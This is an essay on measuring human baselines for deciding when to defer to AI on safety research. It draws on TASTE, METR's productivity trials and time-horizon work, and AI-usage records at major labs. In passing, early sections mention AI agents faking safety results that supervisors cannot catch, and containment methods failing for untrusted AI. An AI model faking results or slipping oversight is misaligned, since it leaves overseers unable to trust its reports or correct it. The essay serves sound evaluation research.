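# Human baselines for trusting AI with safety research when few people still work without AI

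## What a human baseline is for, and what "unassisted" means

AI safety research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they don't. Its daily work includes writing tests for deception, building monitors that watch AI systems as they run, and judging whether a new model is safe enough to release. Until recently people did nearly all of it. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a leading proposal for keeping much more capable AI safe is to have AI agents do an increasing fraction of this research.

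Developers who follow that plan need to know when an AI system is good enough for a given piece of work. They usually find out by giving people and the AI the same task and comparing the results. A *human baseline* is the people's measured score, which depends on who took part, how long they had and which tools they could use. Because many researchers now work with AI all day, a score from people working without it has become harder to collect and interpret.

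### Deference, and why people are the yardstick

*Deference* here means relying on an AI system's safety work or judgement without humans redoing it or fully checking it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, mostly uses the word more broadly, for AI systems doing virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The essay also allows for deference on one task at a time, and describes this as likely to matter well before any full handover. This is the kind of deference that a human baseline can inform, since each baseline is for a particular task.

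One reason to defer to AI is the volume of work it could produce. The essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* imagines AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, which is as much as 5,000 people do in an eight-hour day. A human supervisor could still press the "approve" button on each release, but would have no hope of noticing faked safety results, so a company could end up deferring to AI without ever deciding to. Redwood Research also argues that as AI improves, developers who refuse to defer fall further behind their competitors, and that past some level of capability the methods for containing an untrusted AI stop working. The same essay says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that gaining more time would be much better.

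Whether deferring to AI requires a human baseline depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, so if a proof is wrong, someone can find the bad line. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. For example, nobody can look up whether we can learn anything about next year's model from a set of honesty tests on today's. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement of the output is also systematically flawed.

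When nobody can check an AI's work directly, the fallback is to assess the AI itself. Without the AI, a human expert would have made the decision, and experts make errors too. If the AI errs no more often than the expert, relying on it would seem to leave the decision no worse off. This is why people often demand that the AI be at least as good as human experts. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, the AI must outperform humans at all relevant alignment tasks. The *deference threshold* is the score, relative to a human baseline, at which a developer would allow deference on a kind of task. It could be "equal to the average expert" or "ten points above the best expert", for example.

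Equal scores may not mean equal risk, though. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI on human approval concentrates its mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. They also point out that agents with shared weights and training data make correlated errors, so a hundred copies of one model may all miss something that at least one of a hundred researchers would catch. This seems right and is a reason to set the threshold above parity, but a developer still needs the human score to know where parity lies.

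### How one baseline came about

Choosing the better of two research proposals is a fuzzy task, but an important one, because a poor choice of direction can waste a great deal of time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this skill, and its single human score depends on a surprising number of decisions.

They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to generate 135 safety research proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They then recruited ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, from the MATS fellowship programme and the Constellation research centre, and paid them "professional rates". Four researchers rated the proposals for each question. The raters first worked alone, with 90 minutes for each batch of five questions. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical output of a language model) to 5 (what a full-time safety researcher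 might propose) and reported how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, for 60 minutes a batch, and revised their scores.

There was no answer key, so Baig and colleagues made one from the ratings. They counted one rater's preference as the correct answer if that rater was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also capped how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that rater agreed with the answer 77% of the time, and this rate is the human baseline. The best AI model in the study, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

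The 77% depends on how agreement is calculated. It comes from drawing a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair, so the two scores often belong to different people. Agreement rises to 83% if we count only the proposal pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, but that covers 50 of the 92 pairs. When Baig and colleagues randomly varied which over-represented pairs to drop, the figure ranged from 70% to 82%. In the raw ratings, before any discussion or filtering by confidence, the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The threshold in a rule such as "defer once the AI matches the experts" could therefore move by more than ten points even if the experts stayed the same.

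One reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that raters had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. That figure is right (150 minutes for fifteen proposals), and researchers with a day for each might agree more, or less. The method also treats a researcher's preference as the truth, so an AI with better judgement than that researcher would lose points wherever the two differed. A very high score would show that a model predicts expert taste well, but not whether that taste is good.

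The instructions that Baig and colleagues gave their raters explain how to treat near-ties and which quibbles to ignore, and refer anyone less familiar with the field to Anthropic's alignment blog. They contain no rule on web search or AI tools, so a reader can't tell from the instructions alone whether any of the ten people behind the 77% score consulted a chatbot.

### Degrees of assistance

An *unassisted baseline* is a human baseline from people who used no AI on the task. Reports of it should state which other tools they had, since someone with a search engine and someone with only paper both count as unassisted. An *uplifted baseline* is any human baseline that AI help has raised, even if the help was modest. A *team baseline* comes from people working with a named AI system.

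| Degree | What the person may use | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Memory, pen and paper | Unassisted |
| Web search | Search engines, papers, ordinary software, no AI | Unassisted |
| AI for literature search | AI to find and summarise papers, with the ideas left to the person | Uplifted |
| AI chat | AI to answer any question, including the one in the test | Uplifted, and a team baseline if the study names the system |
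| AI agents | AI to carry out whole steps, such as writing code and running experiments, while the person directs | Team |

The boundaries are harder to maintain than the table suggests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, gives an example of a good description of a human baseline at the web-search level. In this hypothetical example, experts get eight hours, molecular modelling software and unrestricted internet access "excluding AI assistance tools", and are paid $200 an hour with bonuses for high scores. But search engines now show AI-written answers above their ordinary results, so a participant can follow the rule in good faith and still read an AI's answer.

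One step up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours to propose ways of training faults such as deception out of small models. AI assistants could help them search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be the researcher's own. This is a sensible compromise and probably close to how such researchers already work. It is hard to enforce, though, because an assistant that summarises twenty papers and lists what each left untried has already helped develop the concept.

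### Unassisted today, or unassisted for years

Everything so far concerns what people had open on their screens during the timed task. "Unassisted" can also describe a person's working history, and someone can easily be unassisted in one sense but not the other.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared an automated judge's labels with those of one human rater, who had AI help during practice and then made 105 scored judgements without it. Those judgements are unassisted by the session standard, but not quite by the history standard, because the rater kept whatever they had learned from the AI during practice. That effect is probably very small here. It would probably be larger for a researcher who has planned experiments and debugged code with AI every working day for three years and then takes a test without it.

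That researcher's score could be higher or lower than it would have been without those three years. They may have lost the habit of working through a problem alone, or they may have become a better researcher by reading more widely and running more experiments than they could otherwise have managed. We can't tell from the session rule which has happened.

A developer who wants a baseline from people who have never used AI has few options. One is a *frozen baseline*, which is a human baseline fixed at a past date or a past set of tools. People tested in 2021 had never used a modern chatbot, but they had not seen the safety problems of 2026 either.

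### What published baselines report

Human baselines were already poor before this problem arose. In *Position*, a paper arguing for more rigorous human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation and drew up a checklist of recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline. They applied the checklist to 115 published human baselines for large AI models and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between human and AI performance, or to support claims of "super-human" performance.

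McCaslin and colleagues cite several faults from that review. Samples are often too small, which makes the human score noisy. Some developers report that a model beats the human average without saying how expert the humans were. Researchers sometimes shorten or alter the human version of a test to save money, so the human and model scores no longer measure quite the same thing.

The standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose would fix much of this. Reports would give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the study recruited them, their scores, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. They would also state how much time and what resources participants had. The standard's examples of resources are internet access and biological design tools, but a careful author would also mention AI, as the model description does. However, no item covers how much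 participants use AI in their ordinary work, so a report could meet the standard in full without addressing the history sense of "unassisted".

McCaslin and colleagues note that a badly run human test gives an artificially low baseline, which may lead evaluators to overstate a model's risk. That errs on the side of caution when the test is for dangerous capabilities. But when evaluators are deciding whether to defer to an AI on safety research, a low human score makes the AI look ready too early.

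### Three changes behind one score

Suppose a laboratory collects an unassisted baseline every year, and the score moves. Three different things may have happened.

People may refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, reported that significantly more software developers were declining to join a study for this reason. Those who still agree may differ from those who decline. This would be a *selection effect*, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out.

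Participants may also use AI covertly. In 2026 MATS gave its fellowship applicants a test of research taste, and MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* lists "Cheated" as one possible result, for applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI tools. This is weak evidence about research studies, because applicants competing for a place have more reason to cheat than paid raters do. Participants can also use AI without meaning to cheat. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes participants in the *AI-free arm* of an experiment, where AI is forbidden, who hear about the tool from colleagues in the other group and informally start using it.

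Or people may have become worse at working without AI after a period of working with it, which is called *skill erosion*.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily these effects can be confused. Suppose ten researchers judge pairs of proposals without AI. Five are right 80% of the time and five 70%, so the baseline is 75%. Next year, the baseline rises to 80% if the weaker five refuse to return, or if all ten return and the weaker five secretly use a chatbot that raises their scores by ten points. It falls to 70% if the stronger five refuse, or if all ten return and work without AI but have lost five points of skill. If the weaker five refuse and the rest have lost five points, the baseline stays at 75% and neither change is visible in the score.

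Telling these apart requires records beyond the scores. A laboratory can detect refusal by keeping a list of whom it invited and who said no. Screen recordings or software logs may reveal covert use. Detecting skill erosion requires testing the same people at two dates, or comparing similar people with different histories of AI use. Even then, reduced effort can be mistaken for lost skill, because both can lower scores in much the same way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that participants who know they are missing out on AI may get discouraged and try less hard.

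## Randomised experiments that needed people to work without AI

A straightforward way to get an unassisted baseline is to randomly assign people's real work tasks to be done with or without AI. METR did this twice with software developers in 2025. The first study produced a usable comparison, but in the second, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR considers its data unreliable.

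### The early-2025 study

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that job. The order matters because a developer who already knew the result could have saved the easy jobs for either the AI or the no-AI condition. The study ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 jobs.

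On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tool. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On AI-free tasks, they could not use generative AI, including language-model code completion. They could still use search engines, even ones that use some AI, so the AI-free times are an unassisted baseline that includes web search. Developers usually recorded their screens, so the researchers could check that they followed the rule.

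Becker and colleagues then estimated how AI changed the time a task took:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Developers took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Beforehand, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

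The interval nearly reaches zero, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. These developers also knew their projects very well, which probably left less for AI to add, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in other settings or for later models, and by now it is weak evidence about current tools. The gap between the time developers thought they saved and the measured effect will stay relevant longer. People who think AI saves them a fifth of their time when it actually slows them down by about that much can't reliably estimate what they would get done without it, so asking them is a weak substitute for an AI-free arm.

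### The late-2025 study

METR began another round of the experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original 16 developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of which were smaller and less mature. The basic design stayed the same, but the pay fell by two thirds.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
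| Tasks | 246 | Over 800, across 143 code repositories |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: −18% (−38% to +9%); new: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and new ones 4% less. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so in conversation, but it treats the new data as only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and calls this type of trial "now unreliable".

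### How the AI-free arm failed

More and more developers refused to join METR's experiment, which required them to do about half their tasks without AI, even though they could choose the tasks and were paid to work on their own projects. One of the original participants was torn between wanting to help and liking AI too much to give it up. METR infers that the developers it lost have the highest hopes for AI, and they may also be the ones AI helps most.

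Developers who did join could still avoid AI-free work by keeping tasks off the list. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Having developers write the list before the coin flip doesn't prevent this, because they know the flip is coming. Randomisation balances the two arms for the listed tasks, but it can't correct for the tasks left out.

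Other listed tasks were never finished. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if it was assigned to the AI-free arm, and one completed none of their AI-free tasks. This removes tasks from that arm only, so if people tend to give up on the longest tasks, the average AI-free time will be too short and people will look faster without AI than they are.

Timing tasks also became harder. Developers reported their own hours, which is simple when they do one job at a time, but an AI agent can work while the developer does something else. If a developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, does an unrelated job for 30 minutes while the agent works, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result, the task could be counted as taking 20 minutes or 50. Running several agents in parallel makes this worse. The problem mostly affects the AI-allowed arm, so the unassisted times may still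 be accurate, but METR then has no reliable AI-assisted times to compare them with.

METR considers the refusals and withheld tasks more severe than the unfinished tasks, the timing problem and two further problems. Some developers produced work of different quality in the two arms, for example with more tests or documentation in one. Some had also started choosing different kinds of work to suit the strengths of AI agents, so a difference in hours may not reflect a difference in the value of what they produced.

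*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out the late-2025 study, despite its larger size, because of selective task submission and unreliable time reports.

### Lower pay or reliance on AI?

Lower pay could also explain why developers avoided AI-free work. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes the main reason was that developers expected more from AI, and that the pay cut probably contributed. The reason developers gave for holding tasks back fits this view. But METR didn't vary pay at random, and the tools and mix of projects changed along with it, so we can't determine from the data how much each cause contributed.

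The two causes also interact. If the job that needs 2 hours with AI and 20 without is assigned to the AI-free arm, the developer works 18 extra hours, for which METR would pay $900 at the lower rate and $2,700 at the higher one. A developer who values their time at $100 an hour would submit this job at the higher rate and withhold it at the lower one. If AI saved only half an hour, the pay rate would hardly matter. Better pay would therefore probably bring back some of the missing people and tasks, and METR is considering it, but an unassisted baseline costs more as people expect AI to save them more time.

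### What withheld tasks do to the result

An invented example shows how far withheld tasks can shift an estimate. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI. With AI, half of them take 90% of that time and half take 40%. The average is 65%, so the true saving is 35%.

Now suppose developers withhold 60% of the tasks on which AI helps a lot. Out of every 100 tasks, the study still receives all 50 on which AI helps a little, but only 20 of the 50 on which it helps a lot. The average becomes

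(50 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4) ÷ 70 ≈ 0.76

and the measured saving is about 24%. Every developer followed the rules and the coin was fair, yet the study missed almost a third of the saving.

The real effect could be smaller than in the example. METR's survey found that 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks, but the share of tasks withheld may be much smaller, and METR thinks that selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks. On the other hand, the example leaves out the developers who refused to join, and their absence probably pushes the estimate in the same direction. METR concludes that its figures are likely a lower bound on how much AI helps. Nobody can correct the estimate with confidence, because we don't know how many tasks are missing or how much time AI would have saved on them.

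The missing tasks are a problem for human baselines even if the average AI-free time stays the same. An AI company that collected unassisted scores this way would have few or none for the tasks people have most fully handed over to AI. Those are probably among the first tasks where it would consider deferring to AI.

### Willingness and ability

By late 2025, many experienced developers were reluctant to work without AI, at least for $50 an hour. That doesn't mean they had become worse at working without it. One participant compared doing so to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and someone in that position may walk as fast as ever but resent the time it takes.

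The studies also can't show whether anyone's skill changed. The developers who took part in both METR studies did some tasks without AI each time, but they chose their own tasks, and by the second study some developers were leaving out those they least wanted to do without AI. A change in how long the returning developers took without AI could reflect a change in skill or just different tasks.

METR also studied open-source developers, not safety researchers. Safety researchers write a lot of code, and they are probably also reluctant to write it without AI. But the tasks in these studies were changes to software, which other developers typically reviewed against a project's existing standards. The studies contain no evidence on whether people also resist planning an experiment or judging a research proposal without AI.

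### Human times in METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the *50% time horizon*, which also depends on how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would (for 2 hours and 8 hours it is 4, not 5). Finally, it fits a curve to each model's results:

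chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. Since the horizon is measured in human time, errors in the human times carry over into it.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14, and relied on estimates for the rest.

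Cost and task length are enough to explain this gap, even if reliance on AI played no part. METR estimates how long a task takes people when nobody has attempted it or nobody has succeeded. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave people at most eight hours. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has also played down its data on how often people succeed, arguing that they had little incentive to finish long tasks. At $150 an hour, three successful attempts at a 16-hour task would cost $7,200, and three at each of 26 such tasks would cost about $187,000, not counting failed attempts. Most of the long tasks in the original suite already lacked human times in March 2025, when METR could still run a developer study with a working AI-free arm.

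### What estimated times do to the result

METR has both estimates and real human times for some tasks, so it could compare them. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the task's inferred true length. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours, or 64. Timing one person was only slightly more accurate, with 80% of single attempts falling within a factor of about three.

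These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest listed times are especially likely to have been overestimated. A model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. METR's rough correction cuts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in that analysis, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR is very unsure how large this effect is for leading models and can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A simpler check, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, probably needs to go up instead, by perhaps 20%.

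Leaving out failed human attempts biases horizons in the opposite direction. METR excludes these attempts when it calculates a task's length, so a task that most people failed can look as short as one that everyone finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error in human times as large as the typical spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, since an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

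The doubling time may matter most for tracking progress, but a deference threshold depends on how a model compares with people at a given moment, which is less certain than the doubling time.

A human baseline also depends on who is chosen for it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR acknowledges a related limitation, that its contractors come to each task with little context. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project. The developers in METR's early-2025 study had five years' experience of their projects, so matching their times would be much harder than matching the contractors' times.

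Even perfectly measured human times would not track difficulty for AI evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

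A fixed 50% success rate also isn't the same as human parity. An AI that finishes a 16-hour task half the time has matched skilled people if only half of them finish it, but is far behind if nearly all of them do. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI with people's actual success rates, even though the data are imperfect. This seems the better comparison for deciding when to defer to AI, but it needs more human attempts at long tasks than METR has.

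### METR's latest practice

Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When METR has no reliable human completion times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached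 "borderline above the bar". This task measures models against a reviewer's standard rather than another person's attempt, so nobody has to work without AI, but the result depends on how good the reviewers' judgement is.

METR also estimated human effort after the fact. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison of what people and AI agents spend to achieve the same improvement in a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work per 1% gain in speed. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain, and part of this human baseline comes from an AI model's estimates.

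For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR drew on informal Slack polls and interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. An error as large as the one in the early-2025 study wouldn't turn a twelvefold gain into a loss. But these employees may not have done their jobs without AI for a long time, and the polls had no group working without AI to check their estimates against.

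## Usage records and surveys: how much AI research is still done without AI

METR had to pay developers to work without AI. Records of ordinary work at AI companies suggest that researchers rarely work without it unless asked. But most of these records measure how much people use AI, so we have to infer how much work they do without it.

### Agent time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) compares how long AI agents run with how long people work. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 *agent-workdays* (eight hours of one agent's running time) for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

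A few enthusiasts with dozens of agents each could produce that ratio, so the spending figures are a better guide to how much ordinary staff use agents. OpenAI valued its researchers' agent use at the prices outside customers pay. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the 90th-percentile researcher used more than $7,000 worth. At least half the research organisation was therefore using agents a lot. OpenAI counts everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including infrastructure builders and project managers, and its records don't cover some of the tools they use.

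OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the October figures at $2,400 for the median and $23,000 for the 90th percentile. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), researchers were by then each running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. This figure can't be compared directly with the September report's 3.1, which is per day of human work. For someone who works five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day.

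Agents still fail often. In October they completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. In a breakdown by type of work, their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. But when an agent fails a task, people don't necessarily do it without AI. In the first half of the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Someone who corrects an agent halfway through is still working with AI, so a human baseline from such work would measure people and AI together.

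OpenAI researchers have also started asking each other for less help. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. In 2026 attendance fell, one team stopped holding them, and posts to one of the main internal support channels declined. Those posts recorded people solving each other's problems, presumably often without AI, so the decline leaves the company with fewer new human answers to compare with an AI's.

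### AI-written code and AI-led work at Anthropic

In mid-2026, The Decoder reported that Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code. That figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do or who checked that it worked.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to what people would produce alone. In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from the volume of code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree. The main question is whether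 the extra code is worth as much as the old code, which can't be settled by counting lines.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Anthropic estimates that in August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

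By this estimate, AI-free work makes up less than 10% of the total, and possibly far less, because that figure combines AL0, AL1 and AL2, and only AL0 is AI-free. But the estimate may miss some AI-free work, because Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal documents. These may hold no record of an hour of thinking or a conversation at a whiteboard, which is when we would expect people to work without AI. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such estimates and that it is risky to have AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

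### Task records from Atria Dawn

The most direct count comes from a smaller project. *Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of an AI model for research and engineering, and analyses 769 task records from 56 people who worked on it. Of the 739 records that were clear about AI use, 713 (96.5%) involved AI and 26 did not. Even if all 30 unclear records were also AI-free, the AI-free share would be only about 7%.

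People made more of the decisions than this suggests. In decisions about goals or scope, AI made the proposal in only 16.9% of cases, and people made the final choice in 93.4%. For methods, most commonly, AI proposed an option and a person selected it. A researcher could therefore choose what to study without AI's help, and the record would still count the task as AI-assisted. OpenAI likewise found that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. But it measured output by the amount of text, and plans are short, so its researchers may consult AI about plans more than that fraction implies.

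### One working day by four measures

A researcher might spend four hours one morning choosing the next experiment without AI. That afternoon, the researcher might direct six agents for four hours while they write the code and run the experiment. The agents would have run for 24 hours in total, or three agent-workdays.

| Measure | This researcher's day | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3 | 3.1 (OpenAI, August 2026) |
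| Share of code written by AI | 100% | Over 90% (Anthropic, mid-2026) |
| Share of tasks involving AI | 50% | 96.5% (Atria Dawn) |
| Share of the person's hours spent without AI | 50% | – |

The last row would be the most useful for finding people who still practise working without AI, but none of the measures above provides it. OpenAI's ratio could be the same whether its researchers work without AI for half the day or never. Readers also can't use the figures to rank the three organisations, because each figure measures something different.

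Outsiders can do little to check them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR had inside access to Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to protect confidential information.

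More disclosure by AI companies would help only partly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list what they would most like companies to publish: how fast algorithms are improving, how research spending divides between people and computing, and how much AI contributes to technical advances. All three would be valuable, but none would show how well people do the same work without AI.

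### "How long would this have taken without AI?"

When nobody has done a task without AI, the obvious substitute is to ask people who did it with AI how they would have managed without it. Guo and colleagues asked participants whether they could have completed their own part of each task without AI, and how long it would have taken, assuming the same scope, quality requirements and other resources. Participants gave usable answers for 455 completed tasks.

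| Estimated time without AI | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 minutes | 6.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 10.1% |
| 2 to 8 hours | 23.1% |
| More than 8 hours | 27.3% |
| Infeasible without AI | 33.2% |

An answer of "six hours" is a guess at how long the task would take without AI, and a researcher could check it by having someone do the task unassisted. For 151 of the 455 tasks, the answer was "infeasible", which gives no time to check or average. The median for all 455 tasks is more than 8 hours, because only 39.6% of the answers are 8 hours or less. Leaving out the 151 tasks lowers the median to between 2 and 8 hours. Withheld tasks biased METR's second trial in the same way.

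If we instead gave humans a score of zero on each infeasible task, any AI that ever succeeded would beat the human baseline. A rule of "defer once the AI does at least as well as people" would then let us defer to an AI that was wrong nine times out of ten.

Participants may also call a task "infeasible" for different reasons. They may lack a skill that another specialist has, or may have had a week for something that takes a month without AI. Or the task may involve reading more text than any team could get through. In the first two cases, an unassisted baseline is possible with different people or a longer time limit, but the answers don't show which of the three cases applies.

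All 151 "infeasible" answers came from 27 of the 56 participants. Guo and colleagues rightly point out that this is too many people for a few heavy users to explain the result. But the other 29 may have had easier tasks or a stricter idea of what "infeasible" means. The paper includes neither the questionnaire nor any comparison of the estimates with real attempts. I would trust the table as evidence that participants felt dependent on AI for many tasks, but much less as evidence of how long those tasks take people without AI.

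### Estimates of speed and value

Broader surveys ask people how much AI has improved their work overall. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made them 3 times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. Both estimates can be true, because people may spend the time they save on less valuable things. But they imply very different human baselines, since without AI the same person would work at a third of their current speed yet still produce 50% to 71% of the current value.

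Memory and imagination are weak evidence for either figure. METR says self-reported speedups may be "quite unreliable", because developers in its early-2025 study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. People who now use AI for nearly everything also have few recent tasks done without it for comparison.

Anthropic's staff surveys have further problems. In November 2025, according to a forum post by wunan, the company reported that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 estimated a median gain of twofold and a mean gain of more than threefold. A mean that far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers, and heavy users are probably the people who find AI most helpful. METR reviewed a later staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size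 and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also regards the twelvefold gain from the October 2026 Slack polls as very weak evidence. Infobae explains that employees put little effort into their answers, and that a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

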